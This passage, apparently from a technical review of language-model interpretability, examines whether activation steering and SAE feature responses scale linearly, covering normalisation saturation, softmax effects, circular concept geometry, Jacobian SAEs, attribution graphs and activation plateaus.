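An SAE that reads the residual stream at a later layer still receives the full added vector, so its features can respond nearly linearly even when the layers in between have stopped responding. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the later layers' total response stays bounded however large $\alpha$ becomes. At very high strengths, the added vector dominates the residual stream and the output no longer depends on the prompt. In their experiments on eleven language models, the loss on ordinary text levelled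 off at high strengths, as their result predicts.

*Steering Video Diffusion Transformers with Massive Activations* (2026) reports the same crowding-out in video models, where a few coordinates of the activation vector are naturally very large. Erasing such a coordinate at selected tokens strengthened the attention and MLP outputs there, and amplifying it progressively suppressed both. In a language model, *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) traces a weak steering result to a single normalisation step. Steering vectors trained for layers 23 and 24 of Qwen2.5-Math-7B worked less well than those for neighbouring layers, but inserting a vector just after layer 25's input normalisation recovered most of the lost performance. The learned constants in that step could also have shrunk the vector, so this result doesn't prove saturation.

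The formula depends only on the ratio of $\alpha$ to the activation's length, so a strength in raw units is hard to interpret without knowing that length. Activation lengths vary considerably with depth and between model families, so *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) states strength as a fraction of each activation's own length and tests fractions from 0 to 1. At a fraction of 1, the normalised component in our example is 0.71, which is 29% below the straight line.

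In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) use the normalised component as a "concept score". They trained linear classifiers on activations from seven language models, using data on truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. Classifiers given only the normalised activation did about as well as those given the raw activation, while those given only its length were near chance. For these concepts, the information is in the quantity that saturates. In our example, reaching concept scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 requires strengths of about 10, 31, 58 and 98.

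Length still had an effect when Aparin and Gaintseva held the score at 0.7. The model predicted ordinary text better when the steered vector was 20% longer than the original than when it kept the original length. Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer vector leaves more room for other information. Another possible reason, based on the block equations, is that the next layer receives the same normalised input at either length, but its output is a smaller share of a longer stream.

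### Neuron thresholds and softmax

An MLP neuron responds to steering much as an SAE's encoder does. With ReLU, and leaving normalisation aside for a moment, its output is

$$a(\alpha)=\max(0,\;a_0+k\alpha),$$

where $a_0$ is the neuron's value before ReLU at strength 0 and $k$ is how much each unit of the added direction changes it.

An MLP has thousands of neurons with different thresholds, so its response is a series of straight segments with different slopes, and it need not be monotonic. Suppose one neuron switches on at strength 2 and adds one unit of a later feature per unit of strength, while another switches on at strength 6 and removes two units per unit of strength. The later feature rises to 4 at strength 6, then falls to 2 at strength 8 and 0 at strength 10.

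Normalisation can also prevent a neuron from ever switching on, however strongly the direction is added. If a neuron's input rises by 3 times the normalised component and its bias is −2, it switches on when the component passes 0.67. In our example, that happens at a strength of about 89. With a bias of −4 the neuron never switches on, because the component can't exceed 1 and so adds at most 3.

Many current models, including Llama and Gemma, use smooth activation functions, which round off the kinks in the response curve, and multiply pairs of neuron values. The multiplication can bend the curve upwards, because if both values grow with the strength of the added direction, their product grows roughly with the square of that strength.

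Attention has a different kind of limit. Each token position gives every position it can attend to a score $s_j$, and a softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to 1:

$$w_j=\frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}} .$$

Suppose attention is split between two positions. The first position's score starts 3 below the second's, and the edit raises it by 1 per unit of strength. The first position's attention weight is then 0.05 at strength 0, 0.27 at 2, 0.50 at 3, 0.73 at 4 and 0.95 at 6. The curve is S-shaped, flat at both ends and steepest in the middle.

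Attention then copies content in proportion to the weight. If the content is the added direction itself, the amount copied is $\alpha w$, which is 0.54 at strength 2 and 2.92 at strength 4, so doubling the strength multiplies the copied amount by more than five. Once the weight is close to 1, the copied amount becomes nearly proportional to strength, until normalisation limits it.

The model's last step is another softmax, which turns a score for each token into a probability. Suppose the scores of three candidate words at strength $\alpha$ are 4 for "fine", $2+2\alpha$ for "happy" and $-2+3\alpha$ for "ecstatic". All three scores are linear in $\alpha$, but the probability of "happy" goes from 0.12 at strength 0 to 0.79 at strength 2, then down to 0.50 at 4 and 0.12 at 6. A word's probability rises only while its score rises faster than the average score, weighted by probability, and that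 average rate increases as words with faster-rising scores become more probable.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove this pattern for a simplified model with no normalisation. As steering gets stronger, the probability of most words rises to a peak and then falls, and only the words that the steering vector promotes most keep getting more likely. The total probability of the target concept follows an S-curve. In the eleven real models, the probabilities of words related to the concept mostly peaked as predicted. The share of generated texts containing the concept also mostly followed an S-curve, except where punctuation became the most likely next token. Their steering vectors were differences between average activations on two sets of texts, but the argument about peaks applies to any added direction.

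### Concepts that lie on a circle

The response can also be nonlinear because the concept's values do not lie along one direction. If they fill a flat subspace, adding any direction within that subspace keeps the activation inside it. But the model's activations for the days of the week lie roughly on a circle, so moving them in a straight line generally takes them off it.

A straight line meets a circle at most twice, so if we start at Tuesday's point and add a fixed direction, at most one other strength gives a point on the circle. In the earlier example of evenly spaced days on a circle of radius 1, adding 1, 2 or 5 units of Wednesday's direction to Tuesday gives a vector of length 1.8, 2.7 or 5.7. Adding Friday's direction instead moves the vector inside the circle, as close as 0.43 to the centre. It reaches the circle again at a strength of 1.8, halfway between Thursday and Friday, and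 stays outside at greater strengths. The model may never have produced activations off the circle like these, so we can't assume from its training that later layers will process them as days.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared straight and curved paths between activations in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the model questions such as what day comes four days after Monday, and replaced the layer-28 activation with points along a path between two days' average activations. Probability moved steadily from each day to the next along a curve fitted through all seven averages, but jumped between days that aren't neighbours along the straight line. In some of their tasks, near the midpoint of the straight line, unrelated words became more likely than any single answer.

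They also measured the total distance, along each path, between the outputs and a curve fitted to the model's normal outputs. For weekdays, the total was 0.93 on straight paths and 0.34 on curved ones. For months, it was 1.09 and 0.36. Across these tasks and two others, on letters and ages, the total was on average 2.8 times as large for straight paths. Paths that go through the days in order score better on this measure, but the jumps are visible without it.

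The output can also change unevenly when the edit follows a curved path. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved the activation around the weekday circle at a steady speed. When they did this at layer 2 of Llama 3.1 8B, the output barely changed near each day and changed quickly in between. At layer 28, with few layers left to reshape the signal, the response was smoother. The same path can therefore produce different responses depending on how many layers follow the edit.

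The regions where the output barely changed extended outwards from the seven days like spokes. Sentences that expressed doubt between two days mostly moved the activation inwards along one day's spoke instead of round towards the other day. When a sentence gave the two days even odds, the activation was 21–27% closer to the centre than when the sentence was certain. This fits Olah's account, in which direction represents the day and length represents its intensity. It also suggests that pushing the activation outwards along a day's spoke may disturb the model less than pushing it across the circle. Part of the pattern comes from the weekday names being separate tokens, but a weaker version remained when Gupta and colleagues excluded those tokens from the output.

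### SAE features that tile a curve

An SAE can represent a curve only with straight directions. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* reports that small ReLU SAEs trained on points from a circle spread their feature directions around it, so that each feature was active on one arc. Adding more features kept lowering the training loss slightly until dozens covered the circle.

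If 24 features are evenly spaced around a circle, neighbouring directions are 15 degrees apart and have a cosine of 0.97. Adding 10 units of one direction moves the model's activation vector 9.7 units along the next, although the neighbour's reading also depends on its encoder. On natural inputs, each feature's activation rises and then falls as the concept moves through that feature's arc. Under steering, its reading at the steering site instead rises linearly to values that no point on the circle would give, as the activation vector moves away from the circle.

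Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found this kind of tiling in SAEs they trained on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. For calendar years, most of the SAEs had some features that were active on a particular last digit, so they recurred every ten years, and other features that indicated the decade. For weekdays, different features responded most strongly near different days. Representing a concept well took many more features than the curve has dimensions, and the features' ranges overlapped.

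Bhalla and colleagues argue that steering with a single feature is often weak or brittle because the feature covers one part of the curve, and adding more of its direction pushes the activation off the curve. This remains a hypothesis, since they offer it to explain earlier findings by others. In their own interventions, they moved between the average activations for different values of a concept, and the model's output changed smoothly.

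The feature-manifold study also found a case where tiling stops. When the points varied in distance from the centre as well as in angle, the SAEs gained almost nothing from having more than about two features per dimension, one for each end of each axis. On a circle, that means four features. Each day would then usually be a mixture of two features, and adding one feature's direction would turn every day towards an axis that may not correspond to any day.

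The researchers consider varying distance more realistic, and the shorter spokes for uncertain days support that. But Bhalla and colleagues' SAEs used far more features than this simple solution needs. The number of features an SAE uses for a curve matters beyond steering. In one simulation, an SAE with 100 million features used so many on a single common curve that it learned only 3 million distinct concepts. The researchers who ran the simulation leave open whether real SAEs behave this way.

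The SAE's features may also miss part of a curved concept. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) found that a linear map from the activation could predict about half of the SAE's error vector. In middle layers of Gemma 2, the size of the unpredicted part stayed roughly constant as SAEs grew wider at a fixed sparsity, and new SAEs trained on that part did poorly. Steering adds the error vector back unchanged, so if the unpredicted part contains some of the weekday circle, a push from Tuesday towards Wednesday leaves that portion at its Tuesday value.

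### Curveball Steering

If steering in a straight line fails because concepts are curved, a method that follows the curve should do better. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests this with polynomial kernel PCA, which maps activations into a 20-dimensional space where some curved structure becomes straight. The method takes a straight step in that space, maps the result back to an ordinary activation and restores what the mapping left out.

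They first tried to show that activations lie on a curved surface. They trained networks to compress activations into short codes and expand them again. For 500 random pairs per concept, they then divided the length of the shortest path along the learned surface by the straight-line distance between the codes. The ratio was often well above 1, and they take this as evidence against a linear geometry. But the path is measured in activation units and the straight line in code units, so a high ratio alone doesn't establish curvature. A flat surface would give a ratio of 5 everywhere if expanding the codes stretched all distances fivefold.

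Their second test used artificial data with known curvature. The data formed two groups of points on patches of a sphere, embedded in 512 dimensions. At low curvature, Curveball and linear steering performed alike. At the highest curvatures, points steered with Curveball ended up about a third as far from the data as points steered linearly. Across all combinations of curvature and strength, Curveball came at least as close to the target group as linear steering did in 72.9% of cases.

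The comparison somewhat favors Curveball at high strengths. The most curved sphere had a radius of 0.5 and strengths went up to 20, so the largest linear push was 40 times the radius. In these tests, Curveball mapped its result back to a weighted average of training points, which keeps it near the data at any strength.

The third test used two small language models, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Phi-3.5-mini-Instruct. For four behaviours, the table below shows the largest gain, in percentage points, in the probability of choosing the matching answer to a two-option question. For four traits, it shows the gain in a judge model's score out of 100. "Corrigible" means willing to accept correction or shutdown.

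| Target | Llama, Curveball | Llama, linear | Phi, Curveball | Phi, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 47 | 16 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
| Wealth-seeking | 28 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Self-awareness | 24 | 14 | 25.4 | 0.6 |
| Corrigible | 17 | 21 | 93.4 | 2.1 |
| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |
| Humour | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |
| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |

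Curveball had the larger effect in 10 of the 16 comparisons, linear steering had the larger effect in five, and one was a tie. Curveball's advantage was clearest on the two-option questions. On Llama, linear steering had the larger effect in three of the four trait comparisons, by a large margin on rudeness. Curvature could explain Curveball's advantage, but so could its ability to move each activation by a different amount and in a different direction. On Llama's corrigibility data, the best straight directions for separate clusters of activations differed substantially from the single overall direction.

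The table provides little evidence about proportionality because it reports how large an effect each method achieved, not how the effect grew with strength. The linear vectors were also differences between group averages, not SAE feature directions. The experiments show that moving activations in a straight line is often not the most effective edit, but they don't establish that the effects of doing so are nonlinear.

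### How wide is the linear range?

None of these mechanisms rules out a nearly linear response to small edits. For any smooth function $F$ of the activation,

$$F(\mathbf{x}+\alpha\,\mathbf{d})\approx F(\mathbf{x})+\alpha\,J\mathbf{d},$$

where $J$, the Jacobian, is the matrix of the function's responses to small changes. The error shrinks faster than $\alpha$ does, so every smooth curve looks straight if we zoom in far enough. ReLU neurons aren't smooth at their thresholds, but between two kinks they are exactly linear.

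We can calculate this range for normalisation alone. In our example with an activation of length 100, the response is within 1% of a straight line up to a strength of 14, within 5% up to 33 and within 10% up to 48. There is no general figure for neurons, attention or curved concepts, because their ranges depend on how close each input is to a threshold or a change of weight.

*Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) argues that the range is wide enough to be useful. One Jacobian can serve for many inputs only if it changes little between them, so the study compared the Jacobians of individual layers across related prompts, such as prompts about dogs. In one comparison, their similarity reached about 0.8 in early and late layers and was lower in the middle. A controller built on the linear approximation also kept its error within the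 predicted bound in ten trial runs. However, the controller applies corrections layer by layer, which is easier to approximate linearly than one large push whose errors pass through all the remaining layers.

"Locally linear" also has a meaning that doesn't help predict steering. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) reproduces the output of Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models for a given input using only matrices, with a relative error of around one part in a million. It does so by holding the nonlinear factors, such as the normalisation scale and the attention weights, fixed at their values for that input. Steering changes those factors, so the matrices for the original input no longer describe the steered model exactly. Measurements are needed to find out how quickly they become less accurate as the steering strength rises.

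## Feature-to-feature responses across layers

A single MLP is the shortest part of a model over which to check a linear prediction. In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained one SAE on an MLP's input vectors and another on its output vectors, using small language models from the Pythia family. They then varied one feature of the first SAE, held its other features fixed and recorded one feature of the second. Most of the responses were linear. This is the most direct measurement so far of how one SAE feature responds to another, but it may not carry over to steering because it covers only one MLP and holds the other input features fixed.

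### Responses across one MLP

Both SAEs keep the 32 largest features per token. To draw one curve, Farnik and colleagues took the first SAE's features for a real token and clamped one active feature to a series of other values. For each value, they decoded the features into a vector, ran it through the MLP and encoded the output with the second SAE. The MLP therefore received only the first SAE's reconstruction, without the reconstruction error that steering normally adds back.

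The slope of such a curve at the token's original activation is one entry of the Jacobian. If $f_j$ is the activation of the input feature and $g_i$ that of the output feature, the entry is

$$J_{ij}=\frac{\partial g_i}{\partial f_j} .$$

A value of 0.4 means that a small increase in the input feature raises the output feature by 0.4 times as much. For two active features, the entry works out to

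$$J_{ij}=\mathbf{e}_i\cdot W_2\,\Phi\,W_1\,\mathbf{d}_j ,$$

where $\mathbf{d}_j$ is the input feature's direction and $\mathbf{e}_i$ is the output feature's encoder direction. The matrix $W_1$ turns the direction into a change in each neuron's input. The diagonal matrix $\Phi$ multiplies each change by the current slope of that neuron's activation function, and $W_2$ combines the results into a change in the MLP's output. This is the same-site slope with an MLP inserted between the feature direction and the encoder direction. Only $\Phi$ depends on the input, so while the output feature stays active, the response is nearly straight if the edit hardly changes the slopes of the neurons it reaches.

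A slope describes only small changes, so it predicts the effect of a large edit only if the curve is straight over the whole distance. Suppose an output feature has an activation of 1.5 whenever the input feature is above 2, and 0 otherwise. At an input activation of 2.5 the slope is 0, yet lowering the input by 1 switches the output feature off. The shape of the curve mattered to Farnik and colleagues because they trained their SAEs to make most of the slopes close to zero, so that each output feature would depend on only a few input features. A near-zero slope shows that two features are unconnected only if the curve stays flat.

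Of the 10,000 curves classified, 88% were linear, and another 10% had the shape of a JumpReLU, flat up to some point and then jumping to a straight line. The other 2% were neither, but most of those bent gradually enough that a slope still described them fairly well. Each curve covered activations from 0 to 5, or to one above the original activation if that was higher. The median original activation was 2.5, so a typical curve covered the range from removing the feature to doubling it.

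Farnik and colleagues also tested the slopes at layer 15 of Pythia-410m by subtracting 1 from the input feature in 10 million pairs. This cuts a feature at the median by 40%. The size of the output feature's change nearly matched the slope in 97.7% of pairs, and in 97.5% at layer 3 of Pythia-70m.

Most of the failures in Pythia-70m (2.1% of all pairs) formed a cluster with near-zero slopes but large changes. The remaining 0.4% of pairs were scattered. The cluster came from curves like the invented one above, where the input feature started just above a jump and subtracting 1 moved it below. Pythia's neurons have a smooth activation function, so the MLP can't produce a jump. The jump must come from the second SAE's TopK rule, so the failures are partly a property of the SAE used to measure the response.

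### How much the 88% shows

The percentages count every pair equally, and most pairs are barely connected. At layer 15 of Pythia-410m, the slope for the median pair averaged less than 0.001 in size, so subtracting 1 from the input feature would change the output feature by less than 0.001. Such small responses are easy to predict. One of the strongest pairs, with slopes as high as 0.40, was active on tokens such as "didn" and "couldn", just before "'t". We can't tell from the overall percentages how many strongly connected pairs like this one have straight curves.

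A penalty used in training also made the responses more linear. Farnik and colleagues penalize the absolute values of the slopes in their loss function, and setting this penalty to zero gives a pair of ordinary SAEs. They report that the share of linear curves was "noticeably higher" with the penalty, so 88% is too high an estimate for ordinary SAEs, which are the kind people usually steer with. The penalty may straighten curves by flattening them, since a curve that stays close to zero cannot bend much.

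Several causes of nonlinearity could not appear in this test. The first SAE reads the MLP's input after normalisation, so the curves don't measure how normalisation limits large edits to the residual stream, and the test doesn't involve attention. The input and output features were both active before the edit. The input activations were never negative and few went far beyond their usual range, so the test included nothing like clamping a feature to ten times its maximum.

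The training method is also hard to extend beyond MLPs. Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues (2025), in *SCALAR*, tested it in a toy transformer with 216,000 parameters. They measured how well the model still worked as they cut all but the most important links between two SAEs. Across MLPs alone, Jacobian SAEs did 8.54% better overall than ordinary TopK SAEs, although they did worse in the first and last of the four layers. The researchers could not train Jacobian SAEs effectively across whole transformer blocks. But measuring a response across a block requires only an ordinary SAE on each side.

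### Responses across a whole transformer block

Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, measured this using ordinary public SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M. The SAEs in each pair were one layer apart, so the edit passed through a block's attention, MLP and normalisation steps, while the other token positions stayed fixed. Li multiplied one active feature's activation by 0.9, 0.5 or 0 and compared the resulting change in all the next layer's features with the change predicted from the slopes. The error is the length of the difference between the two changes divided by the length of the true change, so a perfect prediction has an error of 0 and predicting no change gives an error of 1.

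Li used the slopes to make predictions in two ways. The usual method assumes that the same features stay active in the next layer and adds the predicted change to each of them. The alternative adds the predicted change to every feature's pre-activation, including those of inactive features, and then reapplies the activation rule. The table gives the median errors for two pairs of SAEs on the same model and layers, one pair with TopK and one with ReLU.

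| SAEs and method of prediction | Feature cut by 10% | Cut by 50% | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, same features stay active | 0.018 | 0.781 | 0.794 |
| TopK, rule applied again | 0.010 | 0.039 | 0.128 |
| ReLU, same features stay active | 0.003 | 0.027 | 0.075 |
| ReLU, rule applied again | 0.002 | 0.011 | 0.022 |

Li proves that applying the rule again would give no error if the block responded exactly linearly. The small errors in those rows therefore mean that the pre-activations responded almost linearly, even when Li removed a feature completely. The large errors in the top row come from TopK. On the five public TopK pairs, removing one feature changed which features were active at the next layer in 74–89% of cases. The features that switched on or off accounted for 73–84% of the squared size of the change. On the ReLU pair, features that crossed zero accounted for only 5%, because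 a ReLU feature's activation changes gradually around zero instead of jumping.

Small edits look better in the table partly because it reports medians. Cutting a feature's activation by 10% changed the set of active features in only 19–25% of cases on the TopK pairs, so the set stayed the same in the median case. When Li multiplied a feature's activation by four, the set changed in 95–99% of cases.

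In the bottom row, removing a feature is a change ten times as large as cutting it by 10%, and the relative error is also about ten times as large. We would expect this if the block's own response curves gently, because the error would then grow with the square of the edit size, and the relative error in proportion to the edit size. These errors are only for edits that weaken a feature, so they don't show whether the same trend holds when steering strengthens one.

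The slopes worked for almost 98% of Farnik and colleagues' pairs but missed most of the change in Li's TopK SAEs. Both results can hold because the first is a share of pairs, while the second is a share of the total change, which depends more on the features that change most. For example, suppose an edit changes 980 features by 0.01 each, as their slopes predict, and another 20 by 1 each, although their slopes are near zero. The slopes are right for 98% of the features but miss more than 99% of the squared change. Farnik and colleagues also considered only output features that were already active, while Li included those that the edit switched on.

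The switching makes the response look less linear than it is inside the model. Li decoded only the features that switched on or off. On the TopK pairs, the change they implied in the activation vector was, at the median, 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the real one, and a change in the SAE's reconstruction error cancelled the excess. When one feature replaces another with a similar direction, both features' activations jump, although the activation vector may hardly move. Jumps in a TopK SAE's downstream features are therefore weak evidence that the model responded in jumps. Checking the pre-activations or the activation vector would help show whether it did.

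Editing one feature can also affect many others. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) removed 4,065 features, one at a time, from layer 5 of a model trained on data from individual biological cells, and measured the effects on SAE features at layers 6, 11 and 17. The median feature had 284 significant effects, and only 8 features had none. Because the study removed each feature completely, it doesn't show whether the effects grow in proportion to the size of the edit.

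### Attribution graphs

Farnik and colleagues measured whether features respond linearly to each other, whereas the analysis in *Circuit Tracing* makes them linear by construction. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) studied an 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku with a cross-layer transcoder. This relative of the SAE reads the residual stream going into an MLP and predicts the MLP's output, so its features replace the MLP's neurons. Each feature can also contribute to the outputs of later MLPs.

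For one prompt at a time, Ameisen and colleagues replace the MLPs with the transcoder and add back its errors as constants. They also freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation scales at the values the original model had on that prompt. Everything between one feature and the next is then a fixed linear map, and the pre-activation of a later feature $t$ is

$$h_t=\sum_s a_s\,w_{s\to t} ,$$

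where $a_s$ is the activation of an earlier feature $s$ and $w_{s\to t}$ is a fixed weight for that prompt. The sum also includes terms for the prompt's tokens and the transcoder's errors. If an earlier feature has activation 3 and weight 0.5, it contributes 1.5, and doubling its activation doubles the contribution. Only the JumpReLU threshold that turns $h_t$ into an activation is nonlinear. The full set of these links for a prompt is called an attribution graph.

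In one example, the prompt is "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and the model completes the acronym with "DAG". The graph links features for the word "Digital" to features that promote saying a "D", and links those to features that promote "DAG" as a whole.

Because of the freezing, the weights are not exactly the real model's slopes. For example, if an edit made the whole residual stream 10% longer, normalisation in the real model would remove the increase before the next MLP, but the frozen model would pass it on in full. Ameisen and colleagues compare their frozen model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and diverges from it further away.

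They tested the graphs by intervening in the original model. In one test on 20 prompts, they removed each feature in the graphs, one at a time, and measured the relative change in the features downstream. The graph's estimate of how much one feature influences another, directly and indirectly, had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect, so features with higher estimated influence mostly had larger effects. But a rank correlation depends only on order, and each feature was removed completely, so the result does not show that removing half of a feature's activation would have half the effect. The comparison also used absolute values, so it didn't test whether effects had the predicted sign.

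A stricter test applied the same perturbation to the frozen model and the original one, and compared how the activations changed. One layer later, the two changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised mean squared error of about 0.4. If the error is measured relative to the size of the true change, a cosine of 0.8 alone accounts for at least 0.36 of the 0.4, so most of the error came from the direction of the predicted change rather than its size. Over further layers the two changes diverged more, and the predicted size became much less accurate than the predicted direction. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the missing normalisation is responsible.

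Both tests were easier than predicting the effects of ordinary steering, because the researchers froze attention in the original model as well, so their edits could not redirect it. Ameisen and colleagues also point out that direct links are "nearly forced to be confirmed" in these experiments. A direct link is the product of a feature direction, some fixed weights and an encoder direction, so its effect follows from algebra, much as a same-site reading does. The experiments therefore mainly test indirect effects, such as whether suppressing "Digital" also weakens the features two steps later that promote "DAG".

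Setting features to zero often wasn't enough to change the output, so they had to be set to negative multiples of their original activations. In the acronym example, reversing the sign of a feature for saying "A" in the second position had only a minor effect on the model's score for "DAG", while setting it to −5 times its original value had a clear effect. A threshold could explain this, but so could a proportional response that was too small to notice at lower strengths.

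### Linear links that the model may not have

A transcoder can also predict an MLP's output correctly but respond to edits differently from the MLP. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) shows this with a tiny network that computes the absolute value of each of its inputs separately. Olah trained a transcoder on this network with data in which 5% of the examples were the same input, with 1 in the first three positions and 0 elsewhere. The transcoder learned a feature that detected this whole pattern and produced the matching output, although the network has no such feature.

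On the repeated input, the transcoder and the network give nearly the same output. If we lower the first input from 1 to 0.9, the network lowers only its first output, but the transcoder's pattern feature weakens and lowers all three outputs. Their Jacobians therefore differ, and when Olah added a penalty for this mismatch, the pattern feature disappeared. Olah describes these results as very preliminary, but the example shows that a transcoder can closely match a network's output on an input without matching how that output changes when the input changes.

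*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a related problem in a toy model that computes with true and false values, where the transcoder could replace a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps and still match the model's behaviour. If feature A affects C only by switching on B, but the transcoder links A directly to C, the graph would predict that C rises steadily with A, whereas in the model C would not respond until A was strong enough to switch on B.

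### Active features whose inhibition changes nothing

An active feature may also have no visible effect on the model's answer. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* of May 2026 gives the example of a model asked for the colour of grass in one word. Two transcoder features for "green" are active on the same token. They are in similar middle layers, are most active on similar texts, and promote green-related words. Inhibiting one changes the answer from "Green" to "Red", but inhibiting the other doesn't change it.

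The researchers examined the downstream features to explain the difference. The feature that changed the answer was linked to features for naming colours, including one for saying the word "green". The second feature was linked to features for hex codes, the six-character codes that represent colours on web pages. When the researchers asked the model for the hex value of green, inhibiting the second feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue. So the second feature did have an effect, but only on a prompt where its downstream features were relevant.

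An edit could reduce the probability of "Green" from 0.9 to 0.6 without changing the answer, so we can't tell from this example what the response curve looks like below the edit strength at which the answer changes.

To rank the downstream links, the researchers started with the dot product between the earlier feature's direction and the later feature's encoder direction, which they call a virtual weight. The same dot product, taken between features in the same layer, determines the off-target response at the site of an edit. Ameisen and colleagues had found that many large virtual weights connect features that are never active together on ordinary text, so the researchers ranked links higher if their features are often active together.

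This correction is better suited to a feature's ordinary activity than to strong steering, because strong steering can add the feature's direction in contexts where the feature is never normally active. In those contexts, a link that has no effect on ordinary text could activate an unrelated feature.

Anthropic also tested whether knowing the downstream features helps predict which feature will change the model's answer when inhibited. It collected 10 groups of three to five similar-looking features, with only one such feature in each group, and asked another model, Claude Opus 4.7, to rank the features in each group. The score was 0 if the correct feature came first and 1 if it came last, so random guessing would average 0.5. Opus scored 0.457 when given only the texts on which each feature was most active. Adding the words each feature promotes improved the score only to 0.446, while adding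 the downstream features instead improved it to 0.381. With all three, the score was 0.355.

The improvement is modest, and the test covered only ten groups. The researchers also chose the groups so that exactly one feature in each would work, so the test can't measure how common ineffective features are. Anthropic presents the work as preliminary.

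## Perturbations carried through many layers

In steering, the added direction usually passes through many layers before it reaches the output. Across a single MLP or block, the response is often close to linear, at least before the SAE applies its activation rule. Across many layers, however, several experiments have found that later activations barely respond to a small push and then change abruptly over a narrow range of strengths. The flat part of this response is called an activation plateau.

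Plateaus are compatible with the one-layer results because small nonlinearities compound across layers. Suppose we move an activation along a path from point A, at position 0, to point B, at position 1, and each layer shifts it slightly towards the nearer end. As an invented example, a layer could send position $x$ to $3x^2-2x^3$, which never differs from $x$ by more than 0.1.

| Starting position | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
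|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one layer | 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| After three layers | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| After six layers | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

After one layer the response still looks roughly linear. After six it is almost a step.

### The discovery of plateaus

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, ran ten-token passages of web text through GPT-2 small. They perturbed the residual stream at the last token, near the start of the model, and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. In one version, they rotated the activation without changing its length. When they rotated real activations in random directions, the output barely changed until the angle reached about 40 degrees. When they started instead from artificial activations, drawn at random with the same mean and covariance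 as real ones, the output began to change immediately.

Forty degrees is a large rotation. If an activation has length 100, turning it that far requires adding 84 units in a perpendicular direction. Adding 5 units turns it by only 3 degrees.

Heimersheim and Mendel used KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It grows with the square of a small change, so any curve looks flat at the start. Even if every token's score responded in exact proportion to the push, doubling a tiny push would quadruple the KL divergence. The evidence for plateaus is therefore the contrast between real and artificial activations, not the flat start. Heimersheim and Mendel also warned that this contrast might have a trivial explanation, because GPT-2 may behave oddly on activations unlike any it normally produces.

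The distance between the original and perturbed activations at a late layer doesn't have this problem, because it grows in proportion to the size of a small perturbation. Lee and Heimersheim (2024) found in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* that the distance at the final layer grew linearly with the size of small perturbations at layer 6 of GPT-2 small. A plateau in this measure has a low slope, but the response along it can still be proportional. Extrapolating from that slope would give the right distances for small perturbations but badly underestimate those for larger ones.

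*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* extended the finding to newer models. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took two prompts that differed only in their last word, moved the activation after the first layer in a straight line from one prompt's value to the other's, and measured how far the activation at the last layer moved. In Qwen2-0.5B, when they went from "The house at the end of the street was very" to the same sentence ending in "in", the distance stayed nearly constant, jumped sharply, then levelled off again. Between "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", it changed almost linearly. Janiak and colleagues concluded that the residual stream has stable regions, within which the output stays nearly the same, and that prompts with similar continuations tend to be in the same region.

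They then repeated the test on 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts in OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The jumps were sharper in larger models and sharpened during training. Randomly initialised models gave almost straight lines, so the architecture alone doesn't produce the jumps. They report similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma.

### Where the plateaus come from

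In *Activation plateaus: Where and how they emerge*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) studied GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers. Like Janiak and colleagues, they moved an activation from its value on one prompt to its value on another, but they measured the response at every later layer. Each layer flattened the plateaus a little more and sharpened the boundary between them. When they fixed the number of layers between the edit and the measurement, early layers sharpened the response curve more than late ones, but late layers still had an effect.

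Freezing the attention outputs at their average along the path made little difference to the plateaus, but freezing the MLP outputs in the same way removed them completely. The slopes of the MLPs' responses also spiked at the boundaries, where more neurons than usual crossed zero.

Normalisation does not seem essential. The curves were almost identical in a version of GPT-2 Large that other researchers had fine-tuned to work without it. That version started from a model with normalisation, though, so its MLPs may have learned to do some of what normalisation did.

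A later layer can also oppose a change without producing a plateau. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) reports that layers often write the opposite of part of what the previous layer wrote. When the researchers amplified one layer's output, the next layer's correction grew approximately linearly with the amplification. If a layer cancels 60% of every push, the remaining 40% is still proportional to the push. Proportional correction therefore lowers the slope of the response curve but does not create a plateau, which would require the layer to cancel a larger fraction of small pushes than of large ones.

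### Why overlapping features may need error correction

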